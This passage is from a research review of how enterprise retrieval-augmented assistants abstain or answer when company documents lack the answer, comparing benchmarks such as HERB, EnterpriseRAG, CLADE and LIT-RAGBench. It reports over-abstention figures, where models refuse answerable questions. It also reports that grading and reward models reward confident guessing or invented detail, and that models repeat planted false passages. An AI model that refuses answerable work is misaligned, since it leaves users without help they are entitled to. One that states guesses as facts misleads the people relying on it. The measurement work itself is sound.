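Choubey, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) introduced HERB, which simulates a software company with 530 employees and 30 products, in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*. They planned how teams would develop each product, and language models wrote the resulting chat messages, meeting transcripts and documents. The researchers made questions unanswerable by asking about work that had left no evidence. For example, one question asks for demonstration links that a team shared for competitors' products, although the team never discussed competitors.

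In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues at China Mobile (2026) started from 491 real queries in the logs of company search systems in China. They gave each model a query, a set of retrieved documents and about eight instructions, such as those on format, tone and citations. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right topic but lacked enough evidence for an answer. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally in the logs, and the researchers constructed the other 215.

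*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to EnterpriseRAG, simulated an AI company with about 512,000 documents. Most of its researchers work at Onyx, an AI software company. An AI agent wrote each unanswerable question by reading a group of related documents and asking for something just outside what they covered. A search was meant to return near-miss passages, which are on topic or name the right term but do not answer the question.

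| | HERB | EnterpriseRAG | EnterpriseRAG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 699 | 227 | 20 |
| Models tested | 8, as search agents | 13 | 1 |
| Lowest rate of correct abstention | 6.0% (o4-mini) | 6.6% (Qwen3 30B) | 100% (GPT-5.4) |
| Highest rate | 63.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 100% (GPT-5.4) |

GPT-5.4 scored 100% with each of three search methods. In the first two columns, however, even the best model appears to answer a third or more of the questions it should decline, so a company that read only the last column might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

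### Searching can make a model abstain less

HERB shows that the search method matters as well as the model. Choubey and colleagues tried several methods with GPT-4o, and the table lists five. The score for answerable questions is an average out of 100.

| GPT-4o with | Score on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 4.6 | 88.7% |
| GraphRAG, which links people and topics in a network | 10.3 | 63.4% |
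| Vector search | 16.8 | 28.8% |
| Vector and keyword search together | 20.6 | 25.3% |
| An agent that can search repeatedly | 33.0 | 23.0% |

GPT-4o usually identified questions about an imaginary company as unanswerable when it had no documents. Giving it documents made it much more likely to answer questions it should have declined. The passages presumably supplied material for an answer, as a page about the Retail Distribution Review would for a question about the RDR.

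The methods that helped most with answerable questions also tended to do worst on unanswerable ones. GraphRAG's 63.4% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a model that receives little useful material will often decline whether or not an answer exists. Before choosing a system for its high abstention rate, a company should also measure how often it declines answerable questions.

But a model that answers well doesn't have to give more false answers. As search agents, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on answerable questions (28.5 and 25.4), yet Gemini correctly abstained about ten times as often.

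Choubey and colleagues also tried giving models all the documents about the relevant product, about 3% of the collection. GPT-4o then abstained correctly on 59.9% of unanswerable questions, compared with 29.3% when an agent searched the same documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate rose only slightly, from 57.2% to 60.8%, but its score on answerable questions rose from 41.9 to 76.6.

This may be because a search returns only the passages that look most like an answer, while a model given every document can detect that the team never discussed competitors. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Most companies have too many documents to fit in a prompt, but including all the relevant ones might be practical for a narrow question, such as one about a single report with a short manual.

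### Why the scores differ

No model appears in all three benchmarks, so the results cannot show exactly how much each difference between the benchmarks matters. The researchers tested some explanations, and others are inferences from how they built the questions.

**Newer models.** HERB tested models from 2024 and 2025, while EnterpriseRAG-Bench used GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Newer models may be better at this, but none of the papers tested that by running old and new models on the same questions. Age also can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.7% in HERB, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model of the same generation, scored only 33.6% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Within HERB, o4-mini did much worse than the older GPT-4o. All these models are now several releases behind the best ones, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

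Miao and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3 235B, and the one that reasons before answering abstained correctly 18.1 percentage points more often. That seems to contradict AbstentionBench, where reasoning training made models abstain less. Reasoning may be more useful when a model has documents to check, but it is not enough, since o4-mini is also a reasoning model.

**Instructions.** Some EnterpriseRAG prompts included rules for handling evidence, such as reporting missing information. Miao and colleagues compared 157 gap cases with such rules to 69 without them. The rules made a statistically significant difference to abstention in only two of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with them, though that difference could easily be chance.

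This is weak evidence that instructions don't work, because the two groups contained different questions. If the researchers tended to include the rules with harder questions, the comparison would hide a real benefit. Gu and colleagues tested the same questions with and without an instruction to check for missing information, and the instruction helped a lot. But their questions were short, and the models didn't also have to follow eight other instructions.

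Those other instructions could be part of the reason for the low scores in EnterpriseRAG. On a separate set of questions with irrelevant documents mixed in, even the best model followed every instruction in only 26.8% of its responses. A model that has to produce a table with set headings may also be more likely to fill it in when the documents lack the answer, but nobody tested whether shorter prompts lead to more abstention.

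**How close the passages come to an answer.** We might expect near-miss passages to cause more false answers, and the best way to find out is a controlled test that changes only the passages. Comparing these benchmarks doesn't help much, because none of the papers measured how close the passages came on a scale that would allow a comparison. For example, the questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench were meant to attract misleading passages, yet GPT-5.4 answered none of them. Either the model correctly rejected misleading passages, or the passages were less misleading than intended.

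Twenty questions are too few to show that a model never makes this mistake. A model that abstained correctly 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The three search methods used the same questions, so their results do not amount to 60 separate tests. But chance cannot explain the whole gap between the benchmarks. A model that abstained correctly 42.7% of the time would get all 20 right only about once in 25 million attempts.

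The choice of judge made little difference to the abstention rates measured in EnterpriseRAG. Miao and colleagues had three language models mark the responses of four of the tested models, and the abstention rates the judges recorded for each model differed by at most about two percentage points. On a sample that people also marked, the main judge agreed with them about abstention 87% of the time. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 marked its own answers, which is less reassuring, although it is fairly easy to check whether a reply admits that the information is missing.

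The marking rules probably matter more than the judges. EnterpriseRAG counts a response as a failure if the model answers from its own knowledge, even if the answer is correct. In one of its examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and the only passage provided says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France. Under the rules, the model should not answer "Paris". Many of the benchmark's real questions concern law, medicine or other public subjects, so some of the responses it counted as failures may have been correct.

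This makes EnterpriseRAG's scores hard to apply to private terms. A model that breaks the rule on a medical question may still get the right answer from its training, but its training doesn't include the RDR's definition of "active". The model might therefore abstain more often on private terms, or it might abstain equally often on both kinds of question.

The rules also make little allowance for more helpful responses. If an assistant replies, "The documents don't define 'active', but it may mean a paying customer," a judge could count this as an abstention because it admits the gap, or as a failure because it includes a guess. Neither EnterpriseRAG nor EnterpriseRAG-Bench gives extra credit for asking the user a question or suggesting a colleague who might know.

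### Keyword search often beats vector search

An assistant has to look in the right places before deciding that a question is unanswerable. The two most common search methods are keyword search and vector search. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to rare words. Vector search uses a model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In principle, it can find a document about "customers who left" when the question mentions "churn".

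In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, keyword search found 68.4% of the documents needed to answer the questions, and vector search found 46.0%. Keyword search found more even on questions that avoided the documents' wording (43.2% compared with 24.8%), where vector search should have had the advantage.

Sun and colleagues suggest that company vocabulary is rare in the training data of embedding models, which is mostly public text. A model trained without the codename Larkspur may place it near gardening, whereas keyword search only has to match the letters. They also suggest that the training data may include few support tickets and office chats, and that vector search may suit broad questions better than precise ones. They did not test any of these explanations. One way to test the first would be to replace the codenames with ordinary words and see whether the gap between vector and keyword search closes.

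*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026), a benchmark based on a real company's records, tested eight models on questions about 2,341 anonymized documents. When a single document contained the answer, the models were right 62.4% of the time on average with keyword search and 46.1% with vector search. Most of the gap came from questions where only keyword search found all the necessary documents. The researchers think project nicknames, module names and ticket terms helped keyword search, which fits the explanation from Sun and colleagues.

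The advantage may be larger or smaller at other companies. Zheng and colleagues repeated some of their tests on the original documents, which were in Chinese and contained the real names. The result for keyword search differed by 28 percentage points between the two versions, while the result for vector search hardly changed. Keyword search depends heavily on exact wording, so translation or renaming can change its results a great deal.

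Keyword search should also be less useful for redefined words. "Larkspur" probably appears in a few dozen documents, most of them about the customer, but "active" could appear in thousands, making it too common to help the system find the one that defines it. A company could use both kinds of search, as HERB's combined method did, but it would still need a glossary for words like "active".

### Three reasons an answer is missing

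When a search returns nothing useful, the assistant may not be able to tell why. The search may have missed the answer, the user may not have permission to see it, or nobody may have written it down.

| Reason | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | The RDR guide defines "active", but the search missed it | A better search, or a link to the guide |
| Not permitted | The definition is in a folder that only the finance team can open | Someone who can share it or grant access |
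| Not written down | The report's owner chose 28 days and told the team in a meeting | The report's owner |

The benchmarks' unanswerable questions are meant to have no answer anywhere in the documents. In a real company, when a search finds no answer, the documents may well contain one that it missed. Suppose the company's documents answer 90 of every 100 questions that employees ask, and the search finds the answer to 70% of those 90. It will answer 63 questions and fail on 37, and the documents contain the answer to 27 of those 37, or 73%.

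An assistant should search again with different words before it gives up, particularly in a large company. Sun and colleagues found that both keyword and vector search missed more of the necessary documents as the collection grew.

A search can also return a passage that is right for someone else. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) simulated faults in assistants that answer questions about company policies. The returns and legal departments ask one question in identical words, but the correct answer differs between them. The standard search ranked the right document first for only one department. Filtering by the department the question came from ranked the right document first for both, but when the documents' department labels were corrupted, the filter found none of the right documents.

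In another simulated fault, the system used information from the wrong user session. About 78% of responses under this fault were faithful to a retrieved document but still failed the task. For example, one model gave a limit of 30 days when the correct limit was 45. A check that compares the answer with its source would not detect this mistake. The same kind of mistake could happen if a sales employee's assistant found the finance team's definition of "active".

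### Answers the user is not allowed to see

Companies restrict access to many documents, so someone may ask an assistant a question whose answer is in a document they are not allowed to read. Shams included this case, and the correct response was to withhold the answer and not guess.

All nine models had a success rate of zero on these questions because the scoring required the correct answer and counted even a perfect abstention as a failure. In the one published example of this case, the system returned "unknown".

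The models probably never received these questions. Shams mentions that 10,800 of the 38,880 test records ended before the system had built a prompt, because retrieval was unavailable or invalid. That is exactly the number of records in the settings where access was denied, a tool returned nothing, or the system rejected badly formatted data. If so, we can learn little from the result about how models behave when they lack permission. The design is still sensible, because a model can't reveal a document that the software never gave it.

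In a smaller experiment, Shams compared an ordinary system with one that checked the evidence before deciding whether to answer, abstain, reject the evidence or try again. The scoring gave credit for abstaining when an answer would be unsafe. The ordinary system reached a safe outcome in 36 of 72 tests, and the system with checks in all 72. The system with checks also answered correctly in all 24 tests where a correct answer was available, so it was not simply declining everything. The experiment used only one model and eight tasks, and Shams designed both the faults and the checks, so a real company should expect worse results.

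The wording of the reply also needs care, because the existence of a document can be confidential. "You don't have permission to open 'Plan to drop Larkspur'" would reveal almost as much as the plan itself. A safer reply is "I found no answer in the documents you can open," which is true whether the answer is restricted or doesn't exist.

The drawback is that the user can't tell whether to request access or look elsewhere. For less sensitive material, the assistant could say which team to contact. A company could also let everyone see its definitions, even when the reports that use them are restricted. Companies rarely have a good reason to hide what a term like "active" means, and sharing such definitions would prevent many permission problems with private terms.

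### Facts that no document states

Some answers are not in any single document, but a reader can work them out from several, and ENTLORE tests this. One document might report that an engineer worked on a piece of software, and another that the software belongs to a larger project. Neither states that the engineer worked on the project, but a reader can infer it because this company counts work on a part as work on the whole.

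Zheng and colleagues used the company's private records and rules to establish the correct answers to 234 questions, then hid those records from the models. They also wrote 469 questions whose answer was in one document and 204 that required combining stated facts.

The models did much worse on questions about unstated facts. With GraphRAG, the best search method for these questions, they answered an average of 36.2% correctly. Even when the researchers pointed them to the right documents, the models failed on 30.4% of these questions, compared with 12.6% of those with an answer in one document and 6.2% of those that combined stated facts. Better search would therefore help a lot, but it would not eliminate the failures.

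In some of the remaining failures, the models abstained when they should have answered. The prompt told them to use only what they had read and not to assert facts missing from it. In about a fifth of the answers that scored zero, the models said the information was not there. The clearest examples were eight questions about how many people had worked on a project. The models listed the right people but would not give the total because no document stated it.

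An instruction meant to prevent invented answers can therefore also stop the model from making reasonable deductions. A better instruction might tell the model to deduce an answer from the documents when it can, show the evidence, and label the answer as a deduction. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

The same approach could sometimes recover the meaning of a private term. Suppose nobody wrote down the RDR's definition of "active", but past reports list each paying customer's status and last login. Every customer who logged in within 27 days was active, and everyone who had been away for 30 days or more was not. The assistant could not deduce the exact limit of 28 days. But if Larkspur is a paying customer that last logged in 35 days ago, it could reply:

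"Larkspur probably isn't active. I found no written definition, but in past reports every customer who had been away for 30 days or more counted as inactive."

This guess is labeled as a guess and has good evidence behind it, and the report's owner could quickly confirm it. It would be wrong if the company had changed the definition since the last report, which is one reason to mention where the evidence came from.

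Systems also differ in how they respond when they can't work out an unstated fact. The models were right about as often with keyword search (34.0%) as with GraphRAG (36.2%). But of the answers that scored zero, 53% of those with keyword search said the information was missing, compared with 6% of those with GraphRAG. A company that wants to avoid wrong figures in its reports might reasonably prefer keyword search for such questions, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

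Other facts can't be deduced from the documents. If the report's owner announced the 28-day limit in a meeting and no past report shows who counted as active, the assistant can only ask. ENTLORE sets aside questions that depend on private information missing from the documents, where the correct response is to abstain. These questions would be a useful test for private terms whose meaning no one has written down, but Zheng and colleagues report no results for them.

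## Retrieved passages that almost answer the question

Suppose the search for the Larkspur request finds two passages. One is a chat message that mentions the RDR without saying what it is: "Can someone check the RDR numbers before Thursday?" The other comes from the finance team's handbook: "A customer is active if it has a signed contract." The RDR doesn't use this definition. Larkspur has a contract, so an assistant that relies on the handbook will say that Larkspur is active and can cite a source.

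The closer retrieved passages come to answering a question without doing so, the more false answers they seem to cause. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the passages that supported the answer to a legal question and gave models ten others. The models declined to answer 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when the passages came from three search methods that tend to find text on the right topic. They therefore attempted an answer about five times as often with the passages from those search methods.

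### When passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether passages are relevant to a question from whether they are sufficient, meaning that a reader could reach a definite answer from them. In a blog post, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, two of the researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) use the example of which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient.

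The CERN story is a popular myth, so the example also shows that a sufficient passage can be wrong. The definition requires only that the passages support some plausible answer, so that a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the right one.

Passages that support several answers are insufficient unless they show which one applies. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train to Marseille would establish that the country is France.

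By this definition, the chat message about the RDR is clearly insufficient. The finance definition is harder to classify. If the passage shows that it comes from the finance handbook, a careful reader can tell it may not apply to the RDR. But RAG systems usually cut documents into short chunks, and a chunk can easily lose the heading that shows whose definition it is, which makes the passage look sufficient.

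To measure how models handle insufficient passages, Joren and colleagues had people label whether the passages for each of 115 questions were sufficient to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label three larger sets of public questions.

In the hand-labelled set, the passages for about 45% of the questions had too little information to answer them. On these questions, five models abstained between 50% and 73% of the time. GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers (15.4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most (40.4%). These models date from 2024 and the figures come from about 52 questions, so they are only a starting point.

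Joren and colleagues advise against having an assistant abstain whenever its passages are insufficient, because strong models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in the larger sets. Some of those answers came from memory and others from luck, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

An assistant's memory would help much less with private terms, so a company would lose less when the assistant abstained. The assistant could still be right by luck, because "Is Larkspur active?" is a yes-or-no question. If it used the finance definition, it would often give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a company that checked only the answers would not notice.

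### One plausible wrong passage

Telling a model to abstain works well when the answer is missing, but much less well when a passage supports a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, using three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters without training them further.

The questions came from two public collections, and each came with five passages of varying quality:

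| Condition | The five passages | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain the answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three contain the answer and two are near misses | Answer |
| Missing | Five near misses | Abstain |
| Misleading | One edited to support a wrong answer, and four near misses | Abstain |

For the misleading condition, a program replaced the right answer in a real passage with a wrong one of the same kind. In one edited passage, Jaime Jarrín, rather than Ram Nath Kovind, became president of India in 2017. The program could do this for 532 of the 1,000 questions. In a check of 200 edits, 13% were obviously broken, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving out the broken edits made the results slightly worse.

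Setiawan compared five policies for deciding when to abstain. The models had to label every reply as an answer or an abstention, so they could abstain even under the first policy.

| Policy | Answered with misleading passages | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also abstain if they don't contain enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% |
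| Reason first about whether they contain enough | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The second policy worked almost perfectly in the missing condition, where no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either collection. This is better than in the legal test, although these passages were also near misses, perhaps because the answers to Setiawan's questions are specific names or dates, and it is easy to see when a passage doesn't contain one. A legal question may be easier to answer vaguely from passages on the right topic.

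Under the same policy, models given misleading passages answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of questions, depending on the model and the collection. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. Asking the models to reason first helped little.

The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information, and the misleading ones do. A model that read the edited passage and named Jaime Jarrín arguably followed the instruction. Nothing else in the passages contradicted the false statement, so the model could have recognized it as false only from memory.

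The last two policies use that memory. The model answers the question a second time without the passages. If it is at least 50% confident in this second answer, one policy compares that answer with the first answer, and the other compares it with the passages. The system abstains if they conflict. These checks caught many more errors but lost many right answers. Of the questions that the models had answered correctly with supportive passages under the second policy, they now abstained on 49.8% when checking against the first answer and 31.0% when checking against the passages.

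These checks would be even less suitable for private terms, because the system falls back on the passages when the model has no answer from memory. On one collection, Phi-4-mini had no answer from memory for 95% of questions, and comparing its two answers only reduced its responses to misleading passages from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The checks could cause errors when a company has redefined a common word. The model may assign high confidence to the everyday meaning of "active customer", which is a customer that pays. If the search finds the RDR's own definition, the system could detect a conflict with the model's memory and reject the right answer. It would also accept a wrong passage that matched the everyday meaning.

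Setiawan suggests checking whether several passages agree, or running a second, independent search. These checks could catch an isolated error, but they would not show which team's definition applies. Finance may have written fifty documents that use its definition of "active", while the RDR has one short guide.

Under the second policy, the models answered an average of 62.9% of misleading questions in the collection that mostly asks about single facts, but 20.3% in the one that requires combining facts. Setiawan thinks an edit to one fact often clashes with the others. A definition of "active" is more like a single fact, so an assistant may have little else to check it against.

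### General descriptions tempt models to guess

A passage can also be accurate but too general. Suppose a company presentation says that the RDR counts customers as active if they have "used the product recently". This does not give the 28-day limit, and an assistant might guess a plausible 30 days instead. If Larkspur last logged in 29 days ago, the assistant would then wrongly count it as active.

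*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied this problem with questions about which diseases a drug treats or must not be used with. For example, lovastatin treats an inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but a page might say only that it treats hyperlipidemia. The paper compared pages that named the exact disease, only its family, or neither. The models chose from five diseases or said they did not have enough information.

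The table averages results from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions where the wrong options were closely related to the right one.

| The page names | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | 73.9% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| Only its family | 31.3% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 12.3% | 67.9% |

Pages that named only the family led to the most wrong answers. Part of the difference arises because the three groups contained different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each answer with the model's answer without a page. Compared with having no page, a page that named neither raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while one that named only the family raised it by 14.7, a gap of 13.8 points. The gap varied widely, and one of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B, showed almost none.

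A second experiment gives clearer evidence because it used the same questions throughout. The researchers took 130 pages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each, one that named only the disease's family and one that deleted the sentence naming the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when the page named the family, and all three showed the effect. A similar experiment with animals and plants, which replaced the species with its genus, found a drop of 27.7 points.

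Guessing from a general description can be worthwhile. In the disease experiment, keeping the family name produced 12.3 more right answers and 5.1 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, the extra guesses add 7.2 points. With the penalty of 4 used earlier for a wrong entry in the RDR, they lose 8.1 points.

The multiple-choice format may also have encouraged guessing, since the models could not simply reply "hyperlipidemia". When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the family, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of replies gave the family itself. That is an incomplete answer, but a true one. An assistant could do the same with the RDR:

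"The RDR counts customers as active if they have used the product recently, but I couldn't find the exact period."

Telling the models to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. The 14-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version when it answered from a general page.

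### Searching can reduce abstention

If searches often return near misses, searching should also make models abstain less. GPT-4o's results on HERB's imaginary company fit this. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested for the effect in nine models, using 1,188 public questions, half of them unanswerable. The models could search Wikipedia.

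Searching raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of about 2.5 points. For most of these models, searching improved accuracy far more than it reduced correct abstention.

The models did worst on questions that left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state. They abstained on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. The Larkspur request is most like these questions because "active" also has an obvious reading that may be wrong.

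Whether a model abstains seems to depend heavily on what the search retrieves. Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. Six models correctly abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all suggested there was none. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Documents suggesting there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions.

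Company documents probably have the same bias, because people write "Larkspur is active" far more often than "we have never agreed what active means". A company could add such statements to its glossary, such as "'Active' has no company-wide definition, so check with the owner of the report." Xie and colleagues tried something similar by adding ten artificial documents per question to the collection, but correct abstention rose only 3.6 points. They suspect the search often ranked these documents too low. A glossary entry the system always looks up would avoid that problem.

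Instructions helped more. Telling the six models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and showing them examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

### What a passage has to establish

A grounded reply is one that the retrieved passages support. For a private term, this requires a passage that defines the term, and the definition must be the one that applies to the question. A passage that merely contains the term is not enough. For the Larkspur request, an assistant could make four checks:

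| Check | A passage that fails it |
|---|---|
| Does it say what "active" means? | "Larkspur has been very active this month." |
| Is this the RDR's definition? | "Finance counts any customer with a signed contract as active." |
| Did it apply in Q3? | An RDR guide from two years ago, with a limit of 60 days |
| Is it exact enough? | "Active customers have used the product recently." |

The assistant also needs Larkspur's payment status and last login. Even a perfect definition is insufficient without them.

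A language model can do the first and last checks, which require reading the passage. Software could handle much of the other two if each definition had a label with its team and dates, as in the glossaries described earlier. This would be safer than asking the model whether a passage seems sufficient, because the finance definition would seem sufficient. The system could also attach the label to the passage, so that the model and the user both see where the definition came from.

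Assistants should check the dates of retrieved passages carefully because companies keep old documents. Dalmia (2026), in *GVD*, notes that document stores accumulate several versions of the same policy, some of which conflict. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that lets an assistant retrieve only the currently published version. That would prevent many mistakes, but not when the question is about an earlier report.

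A retrieved policy may be out of date or fail to account for local rules. *CAGE-1* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks about an employee's leave and the search returns an outdated policy, although a stricter rule applies where the employee works. The assistant should use the current policy and the local rule, and refer any request for an exception to a person.

When a check fails, the assistant can search for the missing piece. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. One part compares the passages and a draft answer with the request, lists what is missing and starts another search. The system answered 90.1% of a set of public questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. Google didn't report how the system behaves when the missing information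 doesn't exist, which is often the case with private terms.

An assistant that finds only part of the answer should keep the supported part separate from the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that, once models are told to stay within their material, their main remaining fault is adding an unsupported claim to an otherwise supported answer. For example, in "Larkspur is paying, so it counts as active," the first half may come from a billing record and the second may have no source, but the reader can't tell the difference.

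Quoting the definition makes such errors easier to spot:

"The Q3 RDR guide counts a customer as active if it is paying and has logged in within 28 days. Larkspur is paying but last logged in 35 days ago, so it isn't active."

### How far these results apply to company assistants

The precise rates probably don't apply to current assistants, which may follow instructions better and notice more clues. Setiawan did not test any leading models, and the models in *CLADE* had at most 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.4's perfect score in EnterpriseRAG-Bench is encouraging, although the models in EnterpriseRAG did much worse.

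Misleading passages are more likely to remain a problem as models improve. A stronger model can reject a false statement about India's president because it knows more about India, but it knows no more about the RDR than a small model does. If a passage contains the finance team's definition but isn't labeled as theirs, even a perfect reader could not tell that it is the wrong one. A stronger model would have an advantage only if the passage contained a clue, such as a mention of contracts when the question is about product use.

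Real company passages may be easier or harder for an assistant to handle than Setiawan's edited ones. A finance handbook usually has a title, an author and a folder, and if the system keeps these, they could help the assistant notice that the handbook's definition doesn't fit the question. But that definition is fluent and true, whereas some of Setiawan's edits were absurd. A search could also return several passages that use the wrong definition, while Setiawan planted only one.

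A company could test this with a small version of these experiments. It could ask each of 50 questions that depend on private terms five times: with the right definition, another team's definition, a vague description, a passage that only mentions the term, and no passage at all. If the assistant answers just as readily with another team's definition as with the right one, the company should label its definitions before working on the wording of its prompts.

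## Scoring wrong guesses and needless refusals together

When a company scores its assistant's replies in a test, the usual method encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this right-or-wrong marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models. Model A says when it is unsure and never states a falsehood. Model B is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure, and it scores higher under right-or-wrong marking because some of its guesses are right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of marking. In the tenth, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply with made-up details. Giving a model a search tool doesn't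 remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, a wrong guess still scores no worse than "I don't know" under right-or-wrong marking.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's replies during training. If reward models give higher scores to confident detail than to accuracy, the model learns to invent details.

### Stating the penalty in the question

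Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each benchmark question state the confidence threshold t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer would lose three points. Some exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Stating the threshold makes the comparison fairer, because a hidden penalty favours whichever model happens to be cautious enough for it. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it answers, so one model can be best at every threshold. A tester can check for this by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing error rates.

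The remedy has limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The ideal penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does, which varies between users, so any figure in a public benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. This matters less to a company, which can choose a penalty for its own reports. The remedy also treats all mistakes as equally bad and gives no credit for hedging or asking a question.

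A bigger problem for private terms is what Kalai and colleagues call hidden context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this, because nothing in the prompt shows what the user meant. "Yes, Larkspur is active" is the same kind of mistake, and a marker can detect it only if they know the RDR's definition.

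A penalty also helps little with redefined words, since Wu and Xiao found that a model's confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones for such words.

Sources disagree somewhat about which tests should penalize wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software repairs work. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that a model should never make up facts but that in coding it is useful to try things that may fail. Questions about private terms clearly belong with the factual questions, because an answer such as "Larkspur: active" is pasted into the RDR without the kind of test that can catch a bad software repair.

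### Abstaining too often

A test made up only of unanswerable questions has the opposite fault, because an assistant that always abstains gets full marks. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error. It has 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, with documents that contain the answers. It also has 60 unanswerable questions. For 54 of these, the researchers removed the passages with the answer and left related ones in place. The other six have contradictory or incomplete passages.

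The table averages the results in Japanese and English for four of the 15 models.

| Model | Correct abstention | Over-abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% | 32.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining on unanswerable questions, but it also abstained most often when it had the answer. GPT-5 did almost as well on the unanswerable questions and over-abstained only a quarter as often. Llama did badly on both, so over-abstention does not always result from caution. Itai and colleagues think weaker models may abstain because they can't work out the answer. If so, some of these refusals are not strictly over-abstention, since the model could not have answered correctly.

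These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test is small. Claude declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese but 20 in English, although the English questions were translations of the Japanese ones. A company should therefore measure needless refusals in the languages its employees use.

*Command A* (2025), from Cohere, which sells language models to companies, reports two scores for questions about workplace policies and technical documents. They measure whether a model correctly judged whether the documents contained an answer. Cohere scored the quality of the answers separately.

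| Cohere model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 96% | 91% |
| Command R+ Refresh (older) | 78% | 95% |
| Command R7B (smaller) | 86% | 76% |

The older model has the best result of the three in the last column. Compared with Command A, it gives four fewer false answers per 100 unanswerable questions but 18 more needless refusals per 100 answerable ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the older model is a better choice than Command A only if a false answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one question in five is unanswerable, a false answer would have to be more than 18 times as bad.

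Command A beats the smaller model on both scores, so fewer false answers don't have to mean more refusals, although Cohere says there is typically a trade-off between the two.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

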